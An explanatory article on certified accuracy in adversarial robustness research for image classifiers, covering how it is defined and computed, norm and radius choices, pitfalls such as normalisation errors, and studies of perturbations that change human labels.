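# Certified Accuracy at a Fixed Radius: How It Is Computed, Reported, Read and Compared

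## What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy measures how well a classifier withstands small changes to its inputs. It is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to a stated size, the radius ε, alters the label. Researchers in provable robustness use it to rank their methods, mostly for neural networks that classify images. They usually report it beside clean accuracy, the fraction of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

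Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a classifier behaves under attack. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the classifier err. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 1.07% of the test images. When an attack could shift every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the error rose to 81.68%. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

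Networks can be trained so that PGD mostly fails against them, but a better attack might still succeed. Wong and Kolter recount that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one machine learning conference before its review period had ended. A certificate proves that no attack, including any invented later, can succeed on a given input within a given set of perturbations.

### The ball, local robustness and the verifier

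The set of permitted perturbations is normally a ball around the input x:

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon\}$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every point in the ball around x. This property applies to a single input. Global robustness is a much stronger requirement that concerns all pairs of nearby inputs.

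Most classifiers compute a score f<sub>j</sub>(x) for each class j and output the class with the highest score, F(x). Whether an input with true label y is safe then comes down to the sign of a single number, the smallest lead that the true class keeps over any rival anywhere in the ball:

$$m_\varepsilon(x,y)=\min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ \min_{j\ne y}\ \bigl[f_y(x')-f_j(x')\bigr]$$

If this worst-case margin is positive, every point in the ball receives the label y. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of the field, sets up the problem this way, as does *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

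Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so in practice people look for upper and lower bounds on it. An attack tries particular points in the ball, and the lead at any of those points is an upper bound on m. A verifier, the program that tries to issue certificates, usually computes a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, the input is certified. If the attack finds a point where the lead is negative, the input is proven vulnerable. If the lower bound is negative and every lead the attack found is positive, it remains unknown whether the input is vulnerable.

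A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose ball contains a point with a different label. Without soundness, a certificate guarantees nothing. A verifier is complete if it decides every case given enough time, so any input it then fails to certify has a harmful perturbation. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a robust input because its lower bound is too loose. The known complete methods, in the worst case, take time exponential in the size of the network, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, cut off their verifier after 1,000 seconds per input. If a complete verifier runs out of time, the input remains undecided, as it can with an incomplete verifier.

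Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verification, which never certifies a vulnerable input, from probabilistic verification, which may certify one with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Both kinds of guarantee are called certificates.

### The formula and the ordering

For a test set of n inputs x<sub>i</sub> with true labels y<sub>i</sub>, certified accuracy at radius ε is

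$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and the verifier proves } F(x')=F(x_i)\ \text{ for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\bigr]$$

The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When both hold, the classifier provably outputs the true label throughout the ball. Many methods also produce a certified radius R for each input, which is the largest perturbation size they can prove does not change the prediction. For these methods, certified accuracy at ε is the fraction of test inputs that are classified correctly and have R ≥ ε, so it never increases as ε grows.

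The quantity of real interest is true robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that stay correct under every perturbation in the ball. It is usually unknown. Certified accuracy bounds it from below, and adversarial accuracy, the fraction of inputs that stay correct under the attacks actually tried, bounds it from above:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

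The first inequality holds because the verifier is sound, meaning that every input counted as certified is robust. With a probabilistic verifier, this holds up to the stated chance of error. The second holds because an attack can only succeed on inputs that are not robust. The third depends on the convention that the ball includes the unperturbed input. An input that the classifier mislabels without perturbation therefore counts as a failure under attack, even if the attack changes its label to the right one.

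True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the smaller the gap between those two figures, the more precisely we know it. Wong and Kolter retrained their MNIST network with a method designed to make its robustness provable. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, its accuracy was 98.20% on clean inputs, 95.89% under PGD and 94.18% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within two percentage points. Mao and colleagues report a somewhat wider gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, one certifiably trained network had clean, adversarial and certified accuracies of 78.82%, 67.69% and 64.41%.

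In the same benchmark, however, a network trained only to resist PGD had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of approximately zero. The zero is an extrapolation from the first ten inputs, on each of which the verifier reached its time limit. The near-zero certified accuracy does not show that the network is fragile. Under attack, it still labelled more test inputs correctly than the certifiably trained network, which scored 67.69%. Without proof, its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between roughly zero and 72%.

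An uncertified input may be vulnerable, or it may be robust but unproved, in which case a different verifier might certify it. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports results for two MNIST networks with the same architecture. Both were tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 with two incomplete proof methods, one based on semidefinite programming and the other on linear programming. Each network's training was tailored to one of these methods. The results, converted from errors to accuracies, are as follows.

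| Network trained for | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite method | Certified by the linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite method | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear method | 78% | 7% | 74% |

The first network's certified accuracy is much higher than the second's under one proof method and much lower under the other, although neither network changed between the two measurements. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the classifier and the verifier. All four certified figures are valid lower bounds on robust accuracy, and the higher figure for each network is the more informative.

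### A worked example with ten inputs

Suppose we run a verifier and an attack on a test set of ten inputs, using the same ε for both. The classifier labels inputs 1 to 8 correctly, and the verifier certifies inputs 1 to 6. The attack finds a perturbation that changes the label of input 7. Input 8 is undecided because the verifier finds no proof and the attack finds no such perturbation. The classifier mislabels inputs 9 and 10, and the verifier proves that the wrong label for input 9 stays the same throughout the ball.

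| Measure | Inputs that count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1–8 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 1–6 and 8 | 7/10 = 70% |
| True robust accuracy | 1–6, and possibly 8 | 60% or 70% |
| Certified accuracy | 1–6 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Certified share, regardless of label | 1–6 and 9 | 7/10 = 70% |
| Accuracy among certified inputs only | 1–6, out of 1–6 and 9 | 6/7 ≈ 86% |
| Certified share of the correct inputs | 1–6, out of 1–8 | 6/8 = 75% |

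True robust accuracy is either 60% or 70%, depending on whether input 8 is robust. A stronger attack might break it, lowering adversarial accuracy to 60%, or a tighter verifier might prove it robust, raising certified accuracy to 70%, but both can't happen. The 40% of inputs that count against certified accuracy include two that are misclassified without any attack, one that is proven vulnerable, and input 8, which is unresolved. Certified accuracy alone doesn't show this breakdown, but readers can work it out if the paper also reports clean and adversarial accuracy.

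Adversarial accuracy and the certified share are both 70% in the table, but for unrelated reasons. Input 8 raises adversarial accuracy above certified accuracy, and input 9 raises the certified share above it. A reader who confused the two measures could not detect the mistake from the value alone.

Raghunathan and colleagues describe a real case of the same size, in which other researchers used exact verification on ten inputs to a network with only 72 nodes. At ε = 0.05, the network could be made to misclassify six of them. It misclassified four of the six even without perturbation, so perturbation accounted for only two of the failures. Clean accuracy was therefore 60%, and true robust accuracy, which is rarely known exactly, was 40%.

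### Names, wording and denominators

Certified accuracy is also called certified test set accuracy, verified accuracy or verified robust accuracy. Some authors instead report its complement, usually as certified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter call this robust error, and Raghunathan and colleagues call it an upper bound on adversarial error. The last name is clumsy but exact, whereas readers may mistake "robust error" for the error itself rather than an upper bound on it.

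A more serious difficulty is that published definitions often leave out the requirement that the label be correct. Li and colleagues describe certified accuracy as the fraction of test samples verified to be robust against the adversary, and Mao and colleagues as the ratio of certifiably robust samples in the dataset. Both papers define robustness relative to the true label, so a misclassified input cannot be robust, but read on their own, both phrases fit the 70% certified share in the example as well as they fit the 60%. Melis and colleagues use both senses of robustness within a few pages. Their introduction describes it as a network's ability to preserve its prediction, while their formal definition requires the true class to have the highest score. Where the prose is ambiguous, the formal definition of a robust input determines which inputs count.

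A certificate for the predicted label alone is useful because nobody knows the true label when a classifier is in use, so any guarantee computed then has to concern the prediction. Wong and Kolter state separate corollaries for the true and predicted labels. The first gives their robust error, and the second gives a filter that flags every input without a certificate. This filter catches every adversarial example within the radius but also raises some false alarms. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, likewise centre their certificate on the model's own output, because that output is available at test time.

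The certified share is nearly useless, however, as a score for a classifier. A program that answers "3" to every image is constant on every ball of every radius, so its certified share is 100%, but its certified accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Real networks are less extreme. Wong and Kolter observed that the inputs their MNIST networks misclassified tended to have smaller certified distances to the decision boundary than the rest. The difference between certified share and certified accuracy may therefore often be small, but measuring it requires the labels.

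Accuracy among certified inputs, 86% in the example, is the share of certified predictions that are correct. It is useful to someone who intends to act only on certified predictions, but it is no substitute for certified accuracy because its denominator shrinks as the verifier gets weaker. A verifier that could certify only input 1 would raise accuracy among certified inputs to 100% and lower certified accuracy to 10%. The certified share of correctly classified inputs has a related defect, since a classifier can raise it by getting hard inputs wrong. Certified accuracy avoids both problems by dividing by the whole test set, so mistakes, refusals and timeouts all lower it.

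### From certified error to certified accuracy

Certified accuracy began as a bound on error. Raghunathan and colleagues certified that no attack at the chosen radius could cause more than 35% test error on a network with one hidden layer and a clean error of 4.2%. Wong and Kolter, working at the same time, lowered the bound to 5.82% with a deeper convolutional network. Defences kept failing at the time, so it was natural for both groups to state their results as a limit on the error any attacker could cause.

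Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the bound on error into an accuracy that depends on the radius. They defined certified test set accuracy at radius r as the fraction of the test set that the classifier labels correctly with a prediction that is certifiably robust within an ℓ2 ball of that radius. The definition mentions correctness because they call a classifier certifiably robust when its prediction is provably constant, even if it is wrong. Their method, randomized smoothing, gives an input the label that a base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added. It also returns a certified radius for each input, so one pass over the test set yields certified accuracy at every radius. On ImageNet, they reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for a classifier with 67% clean accuracy, and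 12% at a radius of 3.0 for one with 44% clean accuracy. They called such figures approximate certified accuracies because the certificates rely on random sampling and each has a small chance of being false.

The accuracy form has since become the usual one. Li and colleagues based their leaderboard on it, and Mao and colleagues call it the main metric for certified training. Certified error is one minus certified accuracy.

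## Choosing the norm and the radius

A certified accuracy is meaningful only when reported with its norm and radius. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Melis and colleagues trained reach 65.08% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 but only 35.84% at 8/255. Researchers can choose both the norm and the radius, though most papers use a few standard settings.

### The customary settings

| Norm | Dataset | Customary radii | Usual kind of certificate |
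|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 | Deterministic verifier |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | Deterministic verifier |
| ℓ∞ | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Deterministic verifier |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 1.0 | Randomized smoothing |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.5 to 3.0 | Randomized smoothing |
| ℓ2 | Small colour images | 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 | Lipschitz network |

TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. A Lipschitz network's architecture limits how fast its scores can change with the input, so a certified radius can be computed directly from the gap between the top two scores. The table lists the radii at which papers report certified accuracy. Some methods train at a larger radius than the one they report.

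All five ℓ∞ settings were still in use in 2026, when Melis and colleagues adopted them to align with recent literature. Most come from earlier work. Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, certified MNIST networks at 0.1 when the field began. The value 0.3 appears in early work on adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, ranks CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Certified training could therefore take its radii from the attack literature, and networks are easier to verify at the smaller values of 2/255 and 1/255.

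According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), researchers first confined perturbations to a small ball so that people would not notice them. That reasoning suits a radius of 2/255 on a photograph but not 0.3 on MNIST, where an attacker may turn a black background visibly grey. At 0.3, one can at most require that the digit stay legible.

The customary ℓ2 radii have even less justification. Smoothing gives certified accuracy at every radius, and the customary values are round numbers. For Lipschitz networks, they are multiples of 36/255, so the columns of a results table are evenly spaced in radius. Using customary radii has one benefit, which is that readers can compare figures only at a shared radius. A developer who knows that 5/255 suits the application should certify at that radius and also report certified accuracy at a customary one.

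### How the method determines the norm

The norm should reflect what an attacker can do, but it is often chosen to suit what the verifier can prove. In Li and colleagues' overview of verification methods, those that relax the network into linear constraints fully support ℓ∞ but support other norms only with qualifications. Smoothing with Gaussian noise is tied to ℓ2 mathematically. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than their certified radius, some base classifier has the same class probabilities under noise but a different smoothed label at the perturbed input. A verifier that uses only those probabilities can therefore certify the ℓ2 ball of that radius and nothing beyond it.

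Other kinds of noise suit other norms. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, use uniform noise for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. They argue that real applications need protection in more than one norm because attackers aren't limited to the norm a paper chose. Their hybrid classifier certifies each image twice, once with each kind of noise. If the two predictions agree, it keeps the larger certified radius in each norm, and if they conflict, it abstains.

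For one CIFAR-10 network, adding uniform noise to Gaussian noise raised the average certified radius modestly in ℓ1, from 0.742 to 0.783, and left it at 0.742 in ℓ2. The average certified radius is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with zero for misclassified inputs. Gaussian noise alone gave the same average in both norms because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers the ℓ1 ball of radius R.

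### Units and normalisation

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A greyscale pixel, as in MNIST, has one such value, and a colour pixel has three. Papers on certification divide these values by 255 and state ε on the resulting scale of 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets a value change by up to 8 on the original scale, and the MNIST radius of 0.3 lets it change by up to 76.5.

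Part of the ball may have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no valid image has. A verifier can trim that part because the certificate needs to cover only valid images. Keeping the whole ball is also sound but makes the proof slightly harder.

Normalisation causes more serious trouble. Before an image enters the network, most training code subtracts the dataset's mean μ<sub>c</sub> from each colour channel c and divides by its standard deviation s<sub>c</sub>:

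$$z_c=\frac{x_c-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

A change of ε in the pixel value x<sub>c</sub> becomes a change of ε/s<sub>c</sub> in the normalised value z<sub>c</sub>. Code that mistakenly applies ε directly to z permits pixel changes of only s<sub>c</sub>ε. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations are close to 0.25, so a nominal radius of 8/255 shrinks to about 2/255. On MNIST, where the standard deviation is about 0.31, a nominal radius of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.09.

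The mistake always makes the result look better on these datasets, because their standard deviations are below 1. The effect can be large. The two CIFAR-10 figures at the head of this section, for networks that Melis and colleagues trained separately for 2/255 and 8/255, differ by 29 percentage points. The verifier's proof is still correct, but it applies to a ball with a quarter of the stated radius.

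Under the ℓ2 norm, the same mistake also distorts the shape of the ball. If the channels have different standard deviations, a ball in z is an ellipsoid in pixel space, and the largest pixel ball inside it has a radius of only the nominal radius times the smallest s<sub>c</sub>. The mistake can also occur in randomized smoothing when the code adds Gaussian noise after normalisation, because the certified radius is then in normalised units and the author has to convert it.

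The simplest safeguard is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the verifier, the attack and the noise all work on pixel values between 0 and 1. A second check is to run an attack in pixel space at the stated ε, which should never succeed on an input that a deterministic verifier has certified at that ε. If it does, the units are the first thing to examine.

### How large an ℓ2 ball is

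An ℓ2 radius is harder to picture than an ℓ∞ radius, because it is a budget that the attacker can spend on a few values or spread over many. Changing k values by t steps each on the 0-to-255 scale produces a perturbation of length

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{t\sqrt{k}}{255}$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to ten pixels, 25 to 100 pixels or 8 to 1,000 pixels. The formula reproduces these numbers if "pixel" means a single colour value. The largest customary ImageNet radius, 3.0, allows an attacker to switch nine values from one extreme to the other, or to move 36 values (12 full pixels) by half the range. The smallest Lipschitz radius, 36/255, allows a change of 36 steps to one value.

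The budget allows only a small change to each value when it is spread over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a radius of 1.0 lets all of them change by 4.6 steps at once. An ImageNet image at the usual network input size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the same radius lets each change by less than one step.

A given ℓ2 radius therefore means different things on different datasets. Cohen and colleagues address the objection that certifying a fixed radius is less impressive on a 224 × 224 image than on a 56 × 56 one. If we enlarge the smaller image by copying every pixel into a 4 × 4 block, any change to the picture affects 16 times as many values. The change looks the same, but its ℓ2 norm is four times as large, while its ℓ∞ norm is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images also tolerate more noise before their content disappears,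 so smoothing can use a larger σ and certify larger radii. This explains why ImageNet radii are larger than CIFAR-10 radii, and it means that a reader should not take a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet as three times the achievement of 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in ℓ2 implies a weaker one in ℓ∞. For a perturbation δ of an input with d values,

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{d\,\max_i \delta_i^2}\ =\ \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

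If none of an input's d values changes by more than R/√d, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is at most R. The ℓ2 ball of radius R therefore contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, and a certificate for the ℓ2 ball also covers the ℓ∞ ball. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε this way, a method must certify an ℓ2 radius of ε√d.

| Dataset | Number of values d | √d | ℓ∞ radius sought | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
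| MNIST | 784 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 1/255 | 0.435 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1/255 | 1.52 |

No larger ℓ∞ ball would fit inside the ℓ2 ball, because a perturbation that changes every value by R/√d already has ℓ2 length R. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners touch the surface of the ℓ2 ball and whose other points all lie inside it. When only one value changes, the cube extends to R/√d and the ℓ2 ball extends to R, which is 55 times farther on CIFAR-10.

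This explains why the converted claim is valid but weak. To cover small changes to every value, the ℓ2 certificate must also cover large changes to a few values, which an ℓ∞ attacker at that radius cannot make. A classifier may fail under one of those large changes and still be robust throughout the cube. Its certified accuracy after conversion then understates its ℓ∞ robustness, possibly by a wide margin.

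The usual ℓ2 radii also convert to small ℓ∞ radii. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 converts to 4.6/255, well below the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 converts to slightly less than 2/255. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.52 converts to 1/255. Cohen and colleagues certified a smoothed classifier at 37% for ℓ2 radius 1.0 and 19% for radius 2.0, so its converted certified accuracy at 1/255 must lie between those figures. Some ℓ∞ leaderboard entries are converted from ℓ2 certificates in this way and have the same disadvantage.

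Converting a certificate from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also gives a weak result. The largest change to any one coordinate never exceeds the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, and no larger one. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 therefore yields an ℓ2 radius of only 0.0078. Converting a CIFAR-10 radius from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and back shrinks it by a factor of 55. When a threat calls for a particular norm, a method that works directly in that norm will normally give a more informative result.

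### Whether the classes are far enough apart

A certificate is useful only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball, so the radius must be small enough to ensure this.

One test compares the radius with the distance between classes. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their radius-ε balls overlap, and no classifier can be correct throughout both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. It covers MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes). The last column below is half the smaller of the two minimum distances.

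| Dataset | Typical attack radius | Minimum distance, training to training | Minimum distance, test to training | Largest ε without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

Every customary ℓ∞ radius for MNIST and CIFAR-10 passes. The limit on CIFAR-10 is about 27/255, more than three times the larger customary radius. The limit on MNIST is between 0.3 and 0.4.

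Yang and colleagues also proved that separation is enough, in principle, for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose points of different classes lie at least 2r apart, and consider a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. An input from class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size up to r changes each distance by at most r, so the perturbed input is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other. The label therefore stays the same, except for a possible tie when the perturbation has size exactly r.

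The theorem requires knowing every point that each class can contain, but the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and reason that any closer pairs that exist are too rare to appear in the test sets. The samples also needed a little cleaning. The SVHN minimum leaves out three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet contained three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

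A radius can be hard to achieve even when the classes are well separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other members of its own. A nearest-neighbor classifier would misclassify such an image. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST that have the same distance between classes and finds that networks were less robust on a smoothed variant than on the others.

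A more basic weakness of the test as a guide to ε is that it examines only images in the dataset. The ball around a handwritten 3 may contain a legible 5 that is not in the dataset, and the distances between dataset images would not reveal it.

### Perturbations that change the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images directly. They treat human judgement as the source of the true label, O(x), and define the smallest perturbation that turns an image of class y into a recognisable member of another class:

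$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\ \text{is a class other than } y\}$$

If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball around x contains an image whose true label differs from y. A classifier with a certificate for the label y at x must also predict y for that image, which is an error.

Their automatic procedure takes an MNIST test image, finds the closest training image from another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moves the test image towards it as far as ε permits. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unmodified digits, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

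| ℓ∞ radius on MNIST | Automatic alterations that changed the human label | Manual alterations that changed the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People had no difficulty reading the unmodified digits, since they all gave the same label to 98 of 100 images. The customary radius of 0.3 passes the separation test, yet for at least a fifth of the images, the ball of that radius around the image contains a digit of another class. These rates are lower bounds, because a better search could find more such images.

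Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4, proved in earlier work. On the 100 automatic alterations at that radius, it gave the original test label 96% of the time, consistent with its certificate. It agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the manual alterations, about what guessing would achieve. The proof had correctly established that the network's label was constant in a region where people see several different digits.

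A network can generalise well and still be that insensitive partly because of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly pure black and white, so crude features predict their classes better than they would for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives perturbations of 0.4. When they rotated and shifted the training images slightly, high robustness at large radii became harder to reach and the networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network. High certified accuracy at a large radius on such a uniform dataset may therefore come from features that have little to do with reading digits.

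For colour photographs, the evidence starts at smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. In ℓ2, they show an ImageNet image in which a pineapple replaces a bird at a distance of 19. That is more than six times the largest customary radius, although replacing a smaller object would need a smaller change.

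*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines a commonly used radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The paper's best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It misclassified the other 2,629 test images under attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked each answer as confident or not. The three people then labelled the clean versions. On average, human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

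An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, about 7% of the full test set. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid cases, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had made the image look fairly clearly like another class. If people labelled the 7,371 attacked images outside this group of 2,629 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

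The study is small, and all three raters belonged to the research team. The count of 727 also depends on the rule for validity and on low-resolution pictures that people sometimes misread even when clean. The count may also be too low, because AutoAttack searched only for images that fool one network. A search for images that change what people see might find invalid images in many more balls.

These results imply that 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would be the wrong goal. They do not cap it at 90%, because a classifier can keep the test label even where people would no longer choose it. The best certified accuracy at that radius in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, still far below the level at which human disagreement would matter. On MNIST at 0.3, where their own network reaches 93.98%, human disagreement is already a practical concern. The evidence from Tramèr and colleagues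 implies that a network that keeps the test label on that many balls must be certifiably wrong about some images that people can read.

### Whether ℓp balls are worth certifying

A common criticism applies to all ℓp norms, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. As Mangal and colleagues, who defend work on these norms, describe it, critics object that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep within a ball, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker control over every value of the input. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can drastically change one patch of the camera's image but cannot change the rest.

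Many ordinary changes fall outside the ball as well. Moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel turns black values at the edge of a stroke almost white, a change several times larger than a radius of 0.3. Brightening an ImageNet picture uniformly by 0.01, which few people would notice, is a change of ℓ2 length 3.9, larger than every customary radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certificates, also notes that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. It warns that a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures.

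Mangal and colleagues accept that ℓp balls leave out many of the perturbations that matter, but argue that robustness within them is a minimal requirement for using a model where security is at stake. A classifier that errs after an imperceptible change to its input has failed a very easy test. They also regard ℓp robustness as the foundation for robustness to richer kinds of change. They add that nobody can formally define which images mean the same thing, so nobody can certify the "right" set of perturbations.

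Tramèr and colleagues support this last point with a proof. If we had a distance under which every image was closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task, and any simple norm will be an approximation.

However, whether the claim about a minimal requirement is true depends on the radius. At 1/255 or 2/255 on photographs, a correct classifier should keep its label, and none of the label changes in these studies occurred at a radius that small. At 0.4 on MNIST, the requirement is mistaken, because a correct classifier would have to change its label for most of the images that the researchers altered by hand. At 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the requirement holds for most images and fails for some.

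A minimal requirement is more useful for rejecting classifiers than for ranking those that remain. If two networks have certified accuracies of 60% and 65% at 2/255, the second has passed the easy test on more inputs, but it is not necessarily safer against rotations, stickers or changes of lighting. Mangal and colleagues report mounting evidence that local robustness has benefits beyond robustness itself, but Tramèr and colleagues found a cost on MNIST. Among digits altered at radius 0.3 that people read as a new class, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist PGD at that radius never did.

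## Computing the number with a deterministic verifier

For each test input, a deterministic verifier tries to prove that the worst-case margin is positive for the chosen norm and radius.

### The procedure for one input

Most evaluations begin with the cheapest step and pass only the undecided inputs on to slower ones.

1. The classifier labels the unperturbed input. If the label is wrong, the procedure stops.
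2. An attack such as PGD searches the ball. If it finds a point with a different label, the procedure stops here too.
3. An incomplete method computes a quick lower bound on the margin. A positive bound certifies the input.
4. A complete method splits the problem into smaller ones until it has proved them all, found a harmful perturbation or run out of time.

If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input counts as not certified. The attack in step 2 can't raise certified accuracy, but it keeps the verifier from searching for proofs that don't exist, and it also gives the adversarial accuracy.

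Mao and colleagues first computed interval bounds, then a linear relaxation called CROWN-IBP, and ran the complete verifier MN-BaB only on the remaining inputs, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used the same time limit with another complete verifier, α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools in the 2026 round of an annual verifier contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

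### Interval bound propagation

The simplest lower bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). This method replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network:

$$y=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[-1,1]$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. These three steps prove that y ≥ 0 for infinitely many inputs. If y were the true class's lead over a rival class, the rival could at most tie.

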